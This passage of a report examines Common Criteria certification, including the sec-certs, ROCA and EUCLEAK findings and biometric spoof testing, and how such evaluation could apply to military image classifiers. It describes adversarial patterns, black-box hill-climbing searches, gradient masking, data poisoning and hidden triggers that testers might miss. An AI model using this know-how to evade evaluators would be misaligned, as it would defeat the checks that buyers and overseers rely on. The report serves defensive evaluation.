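A certificate can also be accurate about a component yet give false assurance about the product built on it. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified smartcard that leaked its signing keys through timing, a flaw called Minerva. The card used a certified cryptographic library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. It probably used the fast functions, which the library's Security Target disclosed had no protection against attackers who measure power consumption.

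### Vulnerabilities in thousands of certified products

Janovsky and colleagues estimated how common known vulnerabilities are in certified products using sec-certs, a tool that collects the public documents of all Common Criteria certificates and matches the products to the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability in 88 of 1,631 active certificates and 274 of 3,725 archived ones, or about 7% overall.

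The true share is higher, because the tool could match only 684 products to entries in the database. Just over half of those had a vulnerability. That share is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product often enters the database only when someone reports a flaw in it. Some matches were also wrong. In a sample of 100 matched certificates, 89% of the matches were correct.

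About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, but the evaluators may not have missed all of them, because the vendor may have fixed some in the certified version and the public documents often do not list such fixes. The most common types were buffer overflows, poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information, similar to those in open-source software.

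Janovsky and colleagues also asked whether products with higher grades had fewer or less serious vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN grade | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Products with higher grades tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The researchers call the relationship with severity strong, though by usual conventions a correlation of this size is weak to moderate. The correlation also does not show that evaluation caused the difference. Vendors who pay for high grades may write better software anyway, and products with high grades may be simpler.

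These correlations leave out smartcards, which account for a large share of the high-grade certificates. The public database is not the smartcard industry's main channel for reporting flaws. The study found only two distinct vulnerabilities there, one of them ROCA, and they affected 23 certificates.

#### How one flaw spreads

Many certified products contain other certified products, so a flaw missed in one can spread to others. In *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues mapped the references among 5,394 certificates. An average smartcard relied on nearly two other certified products. The component with the most dependents, 77 other products, was a chip with the ROCA-vulnerable library.

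Tracing this by hand was hard. In June 2017 an Austrian company's warning about ROCA went to all EU members, but it named a firm that had built products on Infineon's chips, not Infineon itself. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards.

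Classifier vendors often start from the same published network and train it further for their own task. A weakness in that network may carry over to several products, so a buyer needs to know which network the vendor used.

### Who pays the evaluator

Janovsky and colleagues conclude that evaluation laboratories have a conflict of interest because vendors pay them, and that this encourages the laboratories to pass products that should fail. They note that researchers had earlier cited the same conflict as one reason NIST was moving away from independent test laboratories for cryptographic products. The argument is plausible, but neither the sec-certs data nor the three cases measure the effect. For example, a laboratory would have reported a pass whether it wanted to please Infineon or had never thought of the EUCLEAK attack.

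Supporters of the scheme can point to three safeguards.

*Accreditation* requires a laboratory to show that it is competent. Under EUCC, a laboratory that wants to evaluate at AVA_VAN.3 or above must also obtain authorisation from the national authority, which interviews its staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation. These checks guard against incompetence better than against a laboratory's wish to keep a customer. The Common Criteria already relied on accredited laboratories, and this did not prevent ROCA or EUCLEAK.

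*Oversight* addresses the incentive more directly. EUCC forbids vendors to assess themselves and separates testing from certification, so a second organisation reviews the laboratory's results. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the authority identifies the affected certificates and can have another laboratory repeat the work. At least every five years, foreign counterparts also assess the certification bodies that issue certificates at AVA_VAN.3 or above.

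Each year, national authorities must check at least 4% of certificates, chosen according to risk. Random selection at that rate would give a certificate valid for five years about an 18% chance of being checked during its life ($1 - 0.96^5$). Because the authorities choose by risk, a suspicious certificate should be more likely to be checked. EUCC has applied only since February 2025, and there is not yet a record from which to judge whether these checks catch lenient laboratories.

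State evaluators do not depend on the vendor's fee. In the American evaluations that Weissman describes, the government did some of this work itself. But state laboratories have limited staff, and a government may have its own reason to keep quiet about a weakness in a product that other countries use. No study compares how often state and commercial evaluators miss flaws.

A military buyer can choose and pay the laboratory itself, so that the laboratory doesn't depend on the vendor for its fee. The laboratory would then want to please the ministry, whose programme office may be as keen as the vendor for the system to pass on schedule. It would be better for someone outside that office to choose the laboratory and receive its report.

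### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate covers one version of a product. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* identifies the certified system as Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one named hotfix. To keep running the certified version, a customer had to decline the next security update and leave the flaw it fixed in place.

An EUCC certificate normally lasts at most five years, and the vendor must ensure that the products it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the certified one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines which changes require a new evaluation. A change is major if it may adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, and minor if it does not.

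| Event | What EUCC requires |
|---|---|
| Minor change to the product | The certification body confirms that the change is minor and adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate |
| Major change to the product | The laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results that still apply |
| New threats to an unchanged product | On review, the same laboratory repeats the affected work, mainly the vulnerability analysis |
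| Exploitable vulnerability that the vendor can fix | The vendor proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate |
| Exploitable vulnerability that the vendor cannot fix | The certification body withdraws the certificate |

The vendor has to watch for reports of vulnerabilities and analyse any that may affect the product, calculating the attack potential where applicable. If the flaw is in a component, the vendor must also inform the holders of certificates that depend on that component. During a review, the certification body may suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend this to a year in total.

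Fixing an exploitable vulnerability normally counts as a major change. To avoid long delays, a vendor may have its patching procedure certified along with the product. The vendor can then release a patch for a critical flaw while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product.

These rules are stricter than the practice sec-certs recorded. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the guidance to keep it switched off. In several updates, vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the evaluated product for reasons given only in an unpublished report.

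EUCC still relies on the vendor to request a reassessment against new attacks. The certification body can order a review if it has good reason, but the regulation gives buyers no such right. The same laboratory then does the work, so it may miss what it missed the first time.

Five years would also be long for a machine-learning defense. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defenses they examined from a conference held that year. A shorter cycle has a precedent in smartcards. According to *Chain of trust*, the German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certificate in a product built from certified layers.

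### A model retrained after acceptance

The vendor of a vehicle classifier will want to update it after delivery, perhaps because the enemy has a new tank or the drones have a new camera. EUCC has no rules specific to machine learning, but retraining looks like a major change under its definitions because it may reduce robustness.

A vendor can argue that a small change to ordinary software has limited effects by listing the modules it altered and explaining why the others behave as before. This argument doesn't work for fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new pictures, even if it alters the parameters only slightly and leaves the code unchanged. A neural network has no such modules, because any parameter may affect the answer to any picture.

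The four-pixel classifier described earlier, without the rounding step, shows how little it takes. The example picture, with pixels of 90, 122, 69 and 102, gave 41 against a threshold of 32, which made the answer "tank" safe up to 2.25 steps per pixel. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the weight of the second pixel from 1 to 0.95. The result becomes

$$90 + 0.95 \times 122 - 69 - 102 = 34.9,$$

and the system still outputs "tank". An attacker who changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ can now lower the result by $3.95\,\epsilon$, so the answer is safe only up to

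$$\epsilon = \frac{34.9 - 32}{3.95} \approx 0.73.$$

A 5% change in one weight has cut the safe range by two thirds, yet a test on unaltered pictures would give the same result as before. Real networks may not react this strongly, but the vendor cannot know whether theirs does without running attacks again.

The evaluator can reuse much of the first evaluation. If the code is the same, the earlier analysis of it and the attack scripts still apply. The evaluator should rerun the scripts against the new parameters rather than reuse the old altered pictures, which may not fool the new model. A drop in accuracy under attack reveals a problem with little work. Even without a drop, the evaluator should spend some time on new attacks, because retraining may have created a weakness that the old scripts do not test for.

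A classifier that keeps learning in service would need further measures, because within hours of delivery it would no longer be the product that was evaluated. The buyer could require the vendor to freeze the parameters between evaluations, and the contract could require a new test for each new set of parameters.

### A weakness that no local patch removes

Some flaws in certified products were harder to remove than a buffer overflow, which a programmer can usually fix by correcting a few lines. Infineon could replace the code behind ROCA, but an update could not strengthen keys that the chips had already generated, so the chips' owners had to replace those keys too.

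Adversarial examples are even harder to fix. A vendor who learns that a pattern makes the classifier label tanks as trucks can add pictures of the pattern to the training data. The retrained model may classify those pictures correctly, but the attacker can run the same search against it and often find another pattern.

Applied literally, EUCC would have the certification body withdraw the certificate if such a weakness was within the required grade and the vendor could not fix it. Withdrawal is right for a checkpoint that relies on the classifier alone. When analysts use the classifier to sort pictures, it would be more useful to withdraw the certificate and issue a new one with a different scope, which EUCC also allows. If a new attack cuts accuracy from 60% to 50%, the vendor could claim 50%, and the buyer could decide whether that is enough.

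The buyer may also be able to contain the weakness outside the model, for instance by sending doubtful images to a person or checking the result against radar. These measures belong in the Security Target as assumptions about the environment, and the evaluator should check that the attack no longer works with them in place.

Releasing a fix before the re-evaluation is finished is riskier for a classifier than for most software, because the retrained model could be weaker than the one it replaces. The buyer should at least have the evaluator run the existing attack scripts on the retrained model before release, which may take only a day or so.

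### Did the scheme fail, or is its success hidden?

Critics of the Common Criteria can point to ROCA and EUCLEAK, vulnerabilities that outside researchers found in products after evaluators had passed them at high levels. They can add that certified products have the same types of flaw as open-source software, and that higher levels hardly reduce the number of known vulnerabilities.

Defenders of certification can answer that the public sees only the flaws that evaluators missed. When an evaluator finds a flaw, the vendor normally repairs it before the certificate appears, and the laboratory's findings stay confidential. If a product fails, there may be no public record of it. The correlation between higher grades and less severe vulnerabilities is loosely consistent with this view.

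Both accounts could be true, and the published record can't be used to distinguish them because it doesn't include the number of flaws evaluators found. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that schemes publish some of their tests and results and explain why a certificate ended. Scheme authorities could also publish the number of exploitable flaws found at each grade without naming any product.

The record gives the fifth premise limited support. A pass is evidence of security, but ROCA and EUCLEAK show that even repeated evaluations at high levels can miss an attack for years. A pass for a machine-learning defense probably deserves less confidence than one for a chip, because its evaluators lack the shared catalogue of attacks and the long experience with similar products that chip evaluators have.

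A defense ministry that commissions its own evaluations would see both failures and passes, so it could estimate what share of weak products its evaluators catch. Suppose the evaluators break 24 of 30 classifiers, and someone later breaks 3 of the 6 that passed, using an attack that was within the required grade at the time of the evaluation. The evaluators then caught 24 of the 27 products known to be weak, or 89%. The true share may be lower, because the other three may also have weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

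## Learned components evaluated under the Common Criteria

The closest experience with learned components comes from biometrics, where evaluators have for more than a decade certified devices that tell a real finger from a fake one. Like an image classifier, these devices examine something an attacker may have prepared, and they make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Many of today's recognition and fake-detection systems also contain trained models.

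### Two German profiles for fake fingers

A fingerprint scanner can mistake a silicone or gelatine cast for a real finger. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) tried such casts on twelve scanners with any fake detection switched off. *Spoof Detection and the Common Criteria* (Breithaupt and Tekampe, 2010) reports that the testers needed only five basic types of fake to find one that fooled every scanning technology every time. In a companion project, BSI tested the few scanners that could detect fakes. Their performance varied widely, and even the best accepted new fakes or simple variations on known materials. The project also produced two Protection Profiles and a "toolbox" of 25 fake types and variations, which BSI updates regularly.

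The first, BSI's *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile* (2009), requires a product to detect every fake in the toolbox. Its assurance package is EAL2 without the vulnerability analysis, plus a basic procedure for handling reported flaws. BSI states that such an evaluation is "deliberately ignoring" attackers who might try different or innovative fakes, and recommends the profile only where assurance about basic functions is enough.

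The second profile adds its own vulnerability analysis, which requires less resistance than the one in EAL2. The evaluator adapts fakes to the scanner being tested, and the scanner must reject every fake that takes less than a certain effort to make. BSI calls this profile the preferred option. It is close to the attack-based approach described earlier, while the first profile is a fixed test.

At least two vendors used the first profile anyway. Global Security Mag reports that Morpho's MSO 301 reader complies with it, and sec-certs lists a 2023 certificate under the same profile for Dermalog's LF10, a scanner that captures four fingers at once. The German government created part of the demand. According to Identity Week's *Dermalog's LF10 becomes first 10 print to gain BSI certification*, scanners that capture one or two prints for government use have had to reject fakes automatically since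 2018, and BSI later extended the requirement to ten-finger scanners. A vendor that needs a certificate to sell to the government will probably choose the profile whose tests it knows in advance.

The LF10's 2023 certificate runs until March 2028 under a profile from November 2009. BSI can keep the toolbox current without changing the profile, but nobody has to look for fakes outside the toolbox. The testing company TÜViT wrote the profile and also tested the LF10, so it knows the fakes well. However, the evaluation involves no second laboratory that might notice fakes missing from the toolbox. BSI sponsored a newer profile that also covers fake detection, the *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile* (2021), but the LF10's certificate does not use it.

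BSI requires the product to answer "real" or "fake", because a confidence score would leave the decision to the surrounding system. If the product does pass on a score, users must not see it, since an attacker could use it to improve the next fake. A classifier buyer could copy this approach, because black-box attackers exploit a classifier's scores in the same way.

### Scoring a fake finger

*Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (Common Criteria, 2011) gives evaluators guidance on scoring such attacks. It uses the general points table but, like the smartcard rules, adds the effort of finding an attack to the effort of repeating it. It assumes the attacker already has the victim's fingerprint but still has to find a "golden fake", a material and method that get past a particular scanner almost every time.

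| Attack | Points for finding it | Points for repeating it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathe on the sensor to revive the last user's print | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cast a fake finger from a mould, for a scanner without fake detection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cast a fake finger from a mould, for a scanner with efficient fake detection | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three scanners fail every grade, because a scanner has to withstand every attack that scores below 20 to pass even AVA_VAN.1.

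Five of the 10 points in the last row come from the vendor selling only to institutions, which makes the scanner and information about it harder to obtain. The detector accounts for the other 5, which represent up to two weeks of work by a proficient person. All 10 points are for finding a fake that works, so once someone publishes the method, a layman can repeat the attack for 0 points. Common Criteria warns that its example scores depend on the method being unpublished.

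The guide also explains how to treat an attack that works only some of the time. The success rate is the share of enrolled users whom the attacker can impersonate. In its example, an attacker with fake fingers impersonates nine of ten users, needing three attempts for each of four users and two for each of the other five. The success rate is therefore 90%, and the average is 22/9, or about 2.4 attempts per impersonated user.

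These figures show how serious the threat is, but the verdict does not depend on them. If one gelatine fake opens a few accounts almost on the first attempt, the scanner fails, even if it rejects silicone, plasticine and glue. Under the same rule, an evaluator considering an attack on the vehicle classifier would disregard its 60% accuracy under attack, unless the Security Target made that rate the requirement.

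A stricter scanner threshold stops more fakes but turns away more genuine users. Common Criteria therefore calls for the laboratory to check the vendor's stated false acceptance rate first, and then attack the scanner at the same threshold. A classifier that rejects suspicious images has the same trade-off, so its buyer should fix the threshold before testing starts.

The guide includes hill-climbing attacks, which closely resemble the black-box searches that machine-learning researchers run to find adversarial examples for classifiers. The attacker feeds the matching software an artificial fingerprint, notes the similarity score, changes the print slightly and keeps the changes that raise the score. Common Criteria guidance described this attack in 2011, so evaluators would have a starting point for assessing digital attacks on learned models.

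### How error rates became pass marks

BSI kept the required test sizes and permitted error rates in a separate document because it expected them to change quickly. The 2011 Common Criteria guide made checking error rates part of functional testing, which confirms that a product works as described, and left the method to a future document.

*Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC 19989, 2020) adds biometric requirements to the Common Criteria catalogue and extra steps to the evaluation methodology. It applies to faces and voices as well as fingers. When calculating an attack's score, the evaluator must consider how easily an attacker can photograph a face or record a voice.

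It defines two error rates for fake detection: the share of attacks that the product accepts as genuine, and the share of genuine users that it rejects as attackers. A buyer needs both, since a device could stop every fake by rejecting everyone. The first rate applies to one "species" of fake at a time, meaning all fakes made by the same recipe. If testers present 100 fakes from each of three recipes and the device accepts 0, 3 and 27 of them respectively, the average is 10%, but an attacker who knows the third recipe succeeds 27% of the time. For the same reason, a military buyer would want a separate rate for each kind of camouflage.

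The third part of the standard sets minimum test sizes and maximum error rates for the functional tests, though the figures are in the paid text and not in the free preview. In the vulnerability analysis that follows, the evaluator tries variations on the fakes and rates any that succeed by attack potential. A product must therefore pass both a test of how often known fakes succeed and a test of how hard it is to make a better one. In the same way, acceptance of a vehicle classifier could include an accuracy requirement and still require a search for new attacks.

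The standard's extra steps for vulnerability analysis cover AVA_VAN.2 to AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5, the grade that assumes the strongest attacker. ISO/IEC has marked Part 1 of the standard for revision, and its working group has drafted a new edition of Part 3.

### Unlocking a phone

An international technical community of vendors, laboratories, governments and academics has written a module that adds requirements to a Protection Profile for mobile devices, covering devices that people unlock with a finger or face. According to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, version 1.1 appeared in September 2022 and is certified. Version 2.0 appeared in February 2025 but is not yet certified, so it falls outside the arrangement under which member countries accept each other's results.

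Both versions require only EAL1, at which the evaluator searches public sources for weaknesses and does not study the product's design. Each has its own toolbox of attacks. Biometrics iTC's evaluator guide, *SD BIO v1.1*, lists among its terms the rates at which strangers are admitted, genuine users are rejected and attacks with fakes succeed.

This arrangement makes sense for phones, because they change every year and manufacturers have to sell them in many countries. But it omits the part of the Common Criteria worth borrowing for a buyer who wants adaptive attacks. It still requires more of the evaluator than the first German profile, which requires no search for weaknesses.

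### What biometric evaluation leaves out

ISO/IEC lists ten sources of weakness in biometric systems, and evaluators of fake detection test five of them. They leave out resemblance between relatives because suitable people are hard to recruit, though an attacker with a twin would not have that difficulty. They also leave out people whose natural features match many others, because such people are hard to find. They exclude surgery from the objective tests because it would require a sacrifice from the test subject.

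The 2011 guide excludes threats against users. It also excludes attacks in which someone registers with a fake finger and later uses it to get in, because their success depends too much on circumstances outside the device.

Another omission would matter more to a military buyer. Breithaupt and Tekampe define a spoof attack as claiming someone else's identity, which excludes merely avoiding recognition, though ISO/IEC counts that as an attack. An enemy tank crew would be satisfied if the classifier missed their vehicle, so a profile based on the narrower definition would leave out the attack they are most likely to try.

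The biometric tests also do little to examine how a learned model was trained. The evaluator presents a finger and records the response, which works equally well whether the detector measures a pulse or runs a neural network. But the ten sources of weakness do not include manipulated training data, and testers would probably miss a hidden trigger unless they happened to present it.

### Standards in preparation

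Biometric standards do not cover learned models in general, and the Common Criteria community recognises the gap. ICCC's *Everything AI and Common Criteria*, a panel description for its 2026 conference, says current evaluation methods "might not fully capture" the security of AI systems. ISO/IEC has started work on *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology* (25959) and on 26160, which would adapt the criteria and methodology to AI functions. CEN/CLC has a European draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282).

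| Document | Scope | Stage and date | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25959 | Attack-potential table for image recognition with deep learning | Working draft; project began on 18 September 2025 | The proposal and descriptions of talks, but not the draft table |
| ISO/IEC 26160 | Notes on applying the assurance requirements and evaluator's steps to AI, and a new class of functional requirements | Registered project, stage 20.00; no publication date given | A short abstract, but not the draft |
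| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act | Draft of May 2026, open for formal comment from 7 May; publication expected in January 2027 | Introduction, contents list and definitions; the requirements are for sale |

The stage and start date for ISO/IEC 25959 come from DIN, the German standards body, which lists ISO/IEC's document among its projects.

#### Attack potential for deep learning

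The proposal for ISO/IEC 25959 responds to the volume of research on adversarial attacks. Evaluators have to search public sources for known attacks, and about 2,750 research papers published between 2022 and 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 that had "buffer overflow". A laboratory cannot read all the adversarial-attack papers during a low-assurance evaluation that should take a few months, so it needs a way to set aside attacks beyond the required grade. According to ISO/IEC, evaluators cannot apply the general scoring table to deep learning without modification or further guidance.

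The new table would restate the five factors in terms used in research papers, such as white-box or black-box access, computing time, the number of queries and how visible the change is. The proposal suggests focusing on different attacks depending on the risk to users.

| Risk | Example | Attacks to concentrate on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Image recognition for personal use | Black-box attacks that need little or no knowledge of the product |
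| Significant | A checkout that recognises goods | Physical attacks shown to work in the real world, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look cheap |
| High | Object recognition for autonomous driving | White-box attacks that can break the same or similar defenses, adapted to real camera angles and light |

The last row is closest to an adaptive attack, since the evaluator would assume that the attacker knows the training data, the network's design and the defense. But the proposal focuses on known attacks on similar defenses, and a vendor's defense may be new. At the lower levels, a defense that only masks its gradients could pass, because the evaluator would skip the attack most likely to expose it. Published scripts also make full-knowledge attacks easy to run, so an evaluator could not safely ignore white-box research even at the lowest level.

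Eight national standards bodies backed the project, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk that one of the project's editors is scheduled to give on 1 October. The eight editors come from China, Korea, Japan and the United States. They are still writing the attack scenarios, and a trial on a model product is only a possible later project. Until such a trial takes place, there will be no evidence that two laboratories using the table would give the same attack the same score.

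#### The two system standards

ISO/IEC 26160 may matter more to the author of a Security Target, who now has to draft requirements such as the vehicle classifier's 60% claim. The new class could provide shared wording that would make vendors' claims easier to compare, but the abstract does not list the class's requirements.

The European draft covers poisoned data and models, adversarial examples, theft of confidential information and model flaws. Its contents list includes adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, events that trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which excludes a tank under a net, but its definition of "model evasion" is broad enough to include one.

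CEN/CLC lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, if the provider justifies the change in its documentation. It cautions that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. This flexibility suits a law that covers many kinds of product, but a buyer who wanted a fixed standard of robustness would have to set one in the contract. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a defense ministry would also have to choose to adopt the standard.

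### Attacking the model or the system around it

The new documents assume that someone will attack the model. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), a talk abstract from the same conference, describes a modular Protection Profile that would apply to any kind of machine-learning system. It observes that current work concentrates on exploiting the model itself, and instead proposes ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing aimed at the AI-specific assets that prEN 18282 defines. The abstract has no test results.

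#### The case for testing the system

For the drone that carries the vehicle classifier, the assets would presumably include the trained parameters, the training pictures and the model's settings. An evaluator would try to copy the parameters from a captured drone, load an altered model or slip pictures into the training data. Each attempt either violates a security requirement or does not, so the evaluator can give a verdict without arguing about error rates. Existing laboratories know how to do this work, and they could use one profile for systems that process pictures, text or sound.

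Testing with altered images would not reveal a weak update mechanism, and an attacker who can replace the model does not need an adversarial sticker. Berghoff and colleagues argue that adaptive attackers may bypass any single published AI defense, so developers need to combine measures at several levels. They also warn of tampering with pre-trained networks and of bugs or back doors in software frameworks.

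System security can also make the model harder to attack, because an attacker who cannot copy the parameters must use a substitute model or queries. But if evaluators tested the model itself, almost every classifier whose claim allows no errors would fail.

#### The case for testing the model

According to the Common Criteria, an attacker who presents a fake finger works outside the digital limits of the system, where encryption and digital signatures do not help. The fake fingers would have fooled BSI's twelve scanners even if an evaluator had found every data link in them secure. Likewise, a tank crew with a printed pattern does not need to touch the drone, its software or its data link.

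The proposal also takes its list of assets from the draft prEN 18282, but not the draft's section on adversarial testing. Unless the full profile includes that section's tests, a product could earn a certificate for AI security without anyone checking how easily an altered picture fools it.

There is also no shortage of tests to draw on. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a report from the European standards body ETSI, catalogues techniques for testers with full knowledge of a model, including several that use gradients.

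#### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is about whether an attacker needs anything that the system protects. An evaluator could measure this by designing the best pattern with the parameters and then the best pattern without them. If the first cut the vehicle classifier's accuracy to 30% and the second only to 55%, protecting the parameters would hinder the attacker considerably, and the system tests would be directly relevant to robustness. If the second pattern instead cut accuracy to 33%, even perfect protection of the parameters would barely hinder the attacker.

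System testing alone cannot support acceptance of a product sold with a defense against adversarial inputs, because the vendor's claim is about the model's answers. A system-level profile is reasonable for an AI product whose vendor makes no such claim, provided the certificate states plainly that the evaluators did not attack the model.

The biometric standard already combines the two approaches. ISO/IEC assigns fake fingers and attacks on the matching algorithm to specialist tests, and leaves other attacks on the data links to ordinary security evaluation. A buyer of a classifier could divide the work the same way.

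### Why the biometric experience may not carry over

Biometrics shows that the Common Criteria can be used to evaluate a component that makes mistakes. Evaluators can set limits on its errors, keep a list of known attacks up to date and score new attacks by the effort they take. But the two certificates under the German profile used the version that does not require evaluators to look for new attacks, so they are weak evidence that laboratories can reliably find new attacks on a learned component.

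The fingerprint task is also unusually narrow. The device makes one classification of an object pressed against its own sensor, and BSI makes the administrator responsible for keeping light and other conditions within an acceptable range. A drone has to recognize vehicles it has never seen, from any angle and in any weather, and may have to distinguish dozens of types.

Physical attacks have limits that digital attacks do not. An attacker has to make each fake finger and bring it to the scanner, so the time and money each attempt takes are easy to estimate. An attacker with a copy of a classifier can try millions of altered pictures on a computer, and may need a printer only for the last step.

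Fakes also fall into a manageable number of types. Twenty-five could cover a large part of what was publicly known in 2010. A cast that fools one scanner may well fool another, but a printed pattern that fools a classifier depends much more on the model it targets. A toolbox for classifiers would therefore have to list methods for computing patterns rather than the patterns themselves.

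## A military acceptance requirement written on this model

A vehicle detector on a drone is harder to evaluate than a fingerprint scanner, but a buyer can base its acceptance requirement on the parts of the Common Criteria that suit learned systems. In this hypothetical example, an army orders drones whose software finds vehicles in camera images, draws a box around each and labels it a tank or a truck. Analysts on the ground check the software's output. The vendor claims that a defense keeps the detector working when an enemy attaches printed patterns to its vehicles.

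### The requirement in plain words

1. *Claim.* The detector shall find and correctly label at least 90% of tanks and 90% of trucks in unaltered pictures. If an enemy covers at most 10% of a vehicle's visible surface with a printed pattern, the detector shall still find and correctly label at least 60% of tanks and 60% of trucks. It shall report a vehicle in at most 5% of pictures that contain none.
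2. *Design evidence.* Before testing starts, the vendor shall give the evaluator the interface specification, the design documents, all the source code, and a security architecture description that explains why known attacks on similar defenses fail. The vendor shall also supply the trained parameters, the training pictures and settings, a record of its own attempts to defeat the defense, and one command that runs the whole detector on a picture.
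3. *Evaluator's tasks.* The evaluator shall confirm the version, install it using only the vendor's guidance, search public sources and all the design evidence for weaknesses, and write a repeatable script for each test. The evaluator shall design attacks against this particular defense, and for each attack that fails shall show that the attack itself was working. The search shall last six person-months, counted from the day the evaluator reproduces the vendor's own test results.
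4. *Attacker.* The detector shall resist an attacker of moderate attack potential, which is grade AVA_VAN.4. The evaluator shall assume that the enemy has captured a drone and knows the design, and shall give no points for obtaining either.
5. *Verdict.* The evaluator shall score patterns on 300 pictures of tanks and 300 of trucks that neither the vendor nor the designers of the patterns have seen. The detector fails if a pattern leaves fewer than 195 of either 300 correctly labelled, the effect persists on real vehicles photographed from the air, and the attack scores below 20 points. It also fails if it correctly labels fewer than 280 of either 300 without a pattern, or reports a vehicle in more than 8 of 300 pictures that contain none. An authority outside the army's programme office and the test team shall confirm the verdict.
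6. *Residual vulnerabilities.* The evaluator shall list every attack that worked but scored 20 points or more, and every attack that worked only by exceeding the limits in the claim. The programme office shall receive the full list, and the units that fly the drones shall receive a summary of what to watch for.
7. *Re-test.* The evaluator shall rerun all the scripts and spend at least one person-month on new attacks whenever the vendor changes the parameters, the code or the camera, whenever someone publishes an attack that defeats a similar defense, and once a year in any case. If the enemy may have recovered a drone, the re-test shall take place within three months.

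The table shows where each clause comes from.

| Clause | Common Criteria, unchanged | Common Criteria, adapted | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | None | A security requirement, written as success rates | Limit on the size of the pattern |
| Design evidence | Documents, source code, architecture description | None | Parameters, training data, vendor's attacks, single command |
| Evaluator's tasks | Version check, searches, test scripts | Limit on hours, borrowed from smartcard practice | Proof that failed attacks were working |
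| Attacker | Grade and points table | No points for knowledge or access | None |
| Verdict | One attack below the grade fails the product; outside authority | None | Pass marks, unseen pictures, flight test |
| Residual vulnerabilities | List of attacks above the grade | None | Attacks beyond the claim, summary for units |
| Re-test | None | Triggers for product changes and new attacks | Yearly test, trigger for a lost drone |

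The limit on false reports stops a vendor from meeting the other rates with a detector that reports tanks everywhere. The pass marks are stricter than the claimed rates to allow for chance variation in the samples. A detector with a true accuracy of 70% on each vehicle type under attack would pass both pattern tests about 95% of the time, so 70% is roughly the accuracy to aim for.

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attack results picture by picture, which suits an attacker who can alter each picture separately. A tank crew has to choose its pattern before the drone arrives, and the pattern has to work from whatever angle the drone approaches. The requirement therefore scores each pattern across all the pictures. Testing on unseen pictures protects the vendor from patterns that work only because of quirks in one set. The evaluator should score only a few patterns on the unseen pictures,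 because the most damaging of a hundred would owe part of its success to chance.

Starting the clock late stops a vendor from using up the evaluator's time with code that is hard to run. Almost any confirmed attack that two people found in a three-month search would fail the detector, because under the fourth clause one expert needs more than four months to reach 20 points. The main exceptions are attacks that need special equipment, which could score enough to go on the residual list.

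### What American rules require now

The US government already requires tests of military AI under attack. The main documents are the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, and two sections of the defense authorization act of December 2025. DARPA, the department's research agency, has run a program on defenses, GARD, and has started one on attacks, SABER.

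| Rule or programme | Does it require attacks designed against the specific defense? | Who attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | No, only certain kinds of attack | Government test organisations |
| Authorization act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Published summaries mention no such duty | The summaries name nobody |
| GARD | No, it relied on published attacks | A government evaluator, using a contractor's testbed |
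| SABER | It attacks specific systems, whether or not they have a defense | A government-led team with contractors |

#### The 2024 manual

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it would cover the vehicle detector. Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives enemy action, must include data poisoning, extraction and evasion, which means deceiving the system, as a printed pattern does.

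A tester could meet this duty by running a set of published evasion attacks. The manual also tells testers to automate as much of the work as possible, including security testing, which favours fixed test suites. A defense that only masks its gradients might pass these, although a skilled tester is free to go further.

The rules on evidence are much closer to the requirement above. The programme manager must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations also advise on contract terms that would give them the trained parameters and training methods. The testers keep a separate set of pictures that the developer never sees, and the programme manager must set criteria for retesting after the system enters service. The army's requirement could therefore fit within the manual. The main additions would be the attacks designed against the defense, the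 graded attacker and the rule for failure.

This access matters because the government does not build most of the systems it tests. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods from machine-learning research are inadequate for defense programmes because one organisation develops a system and another tests it.

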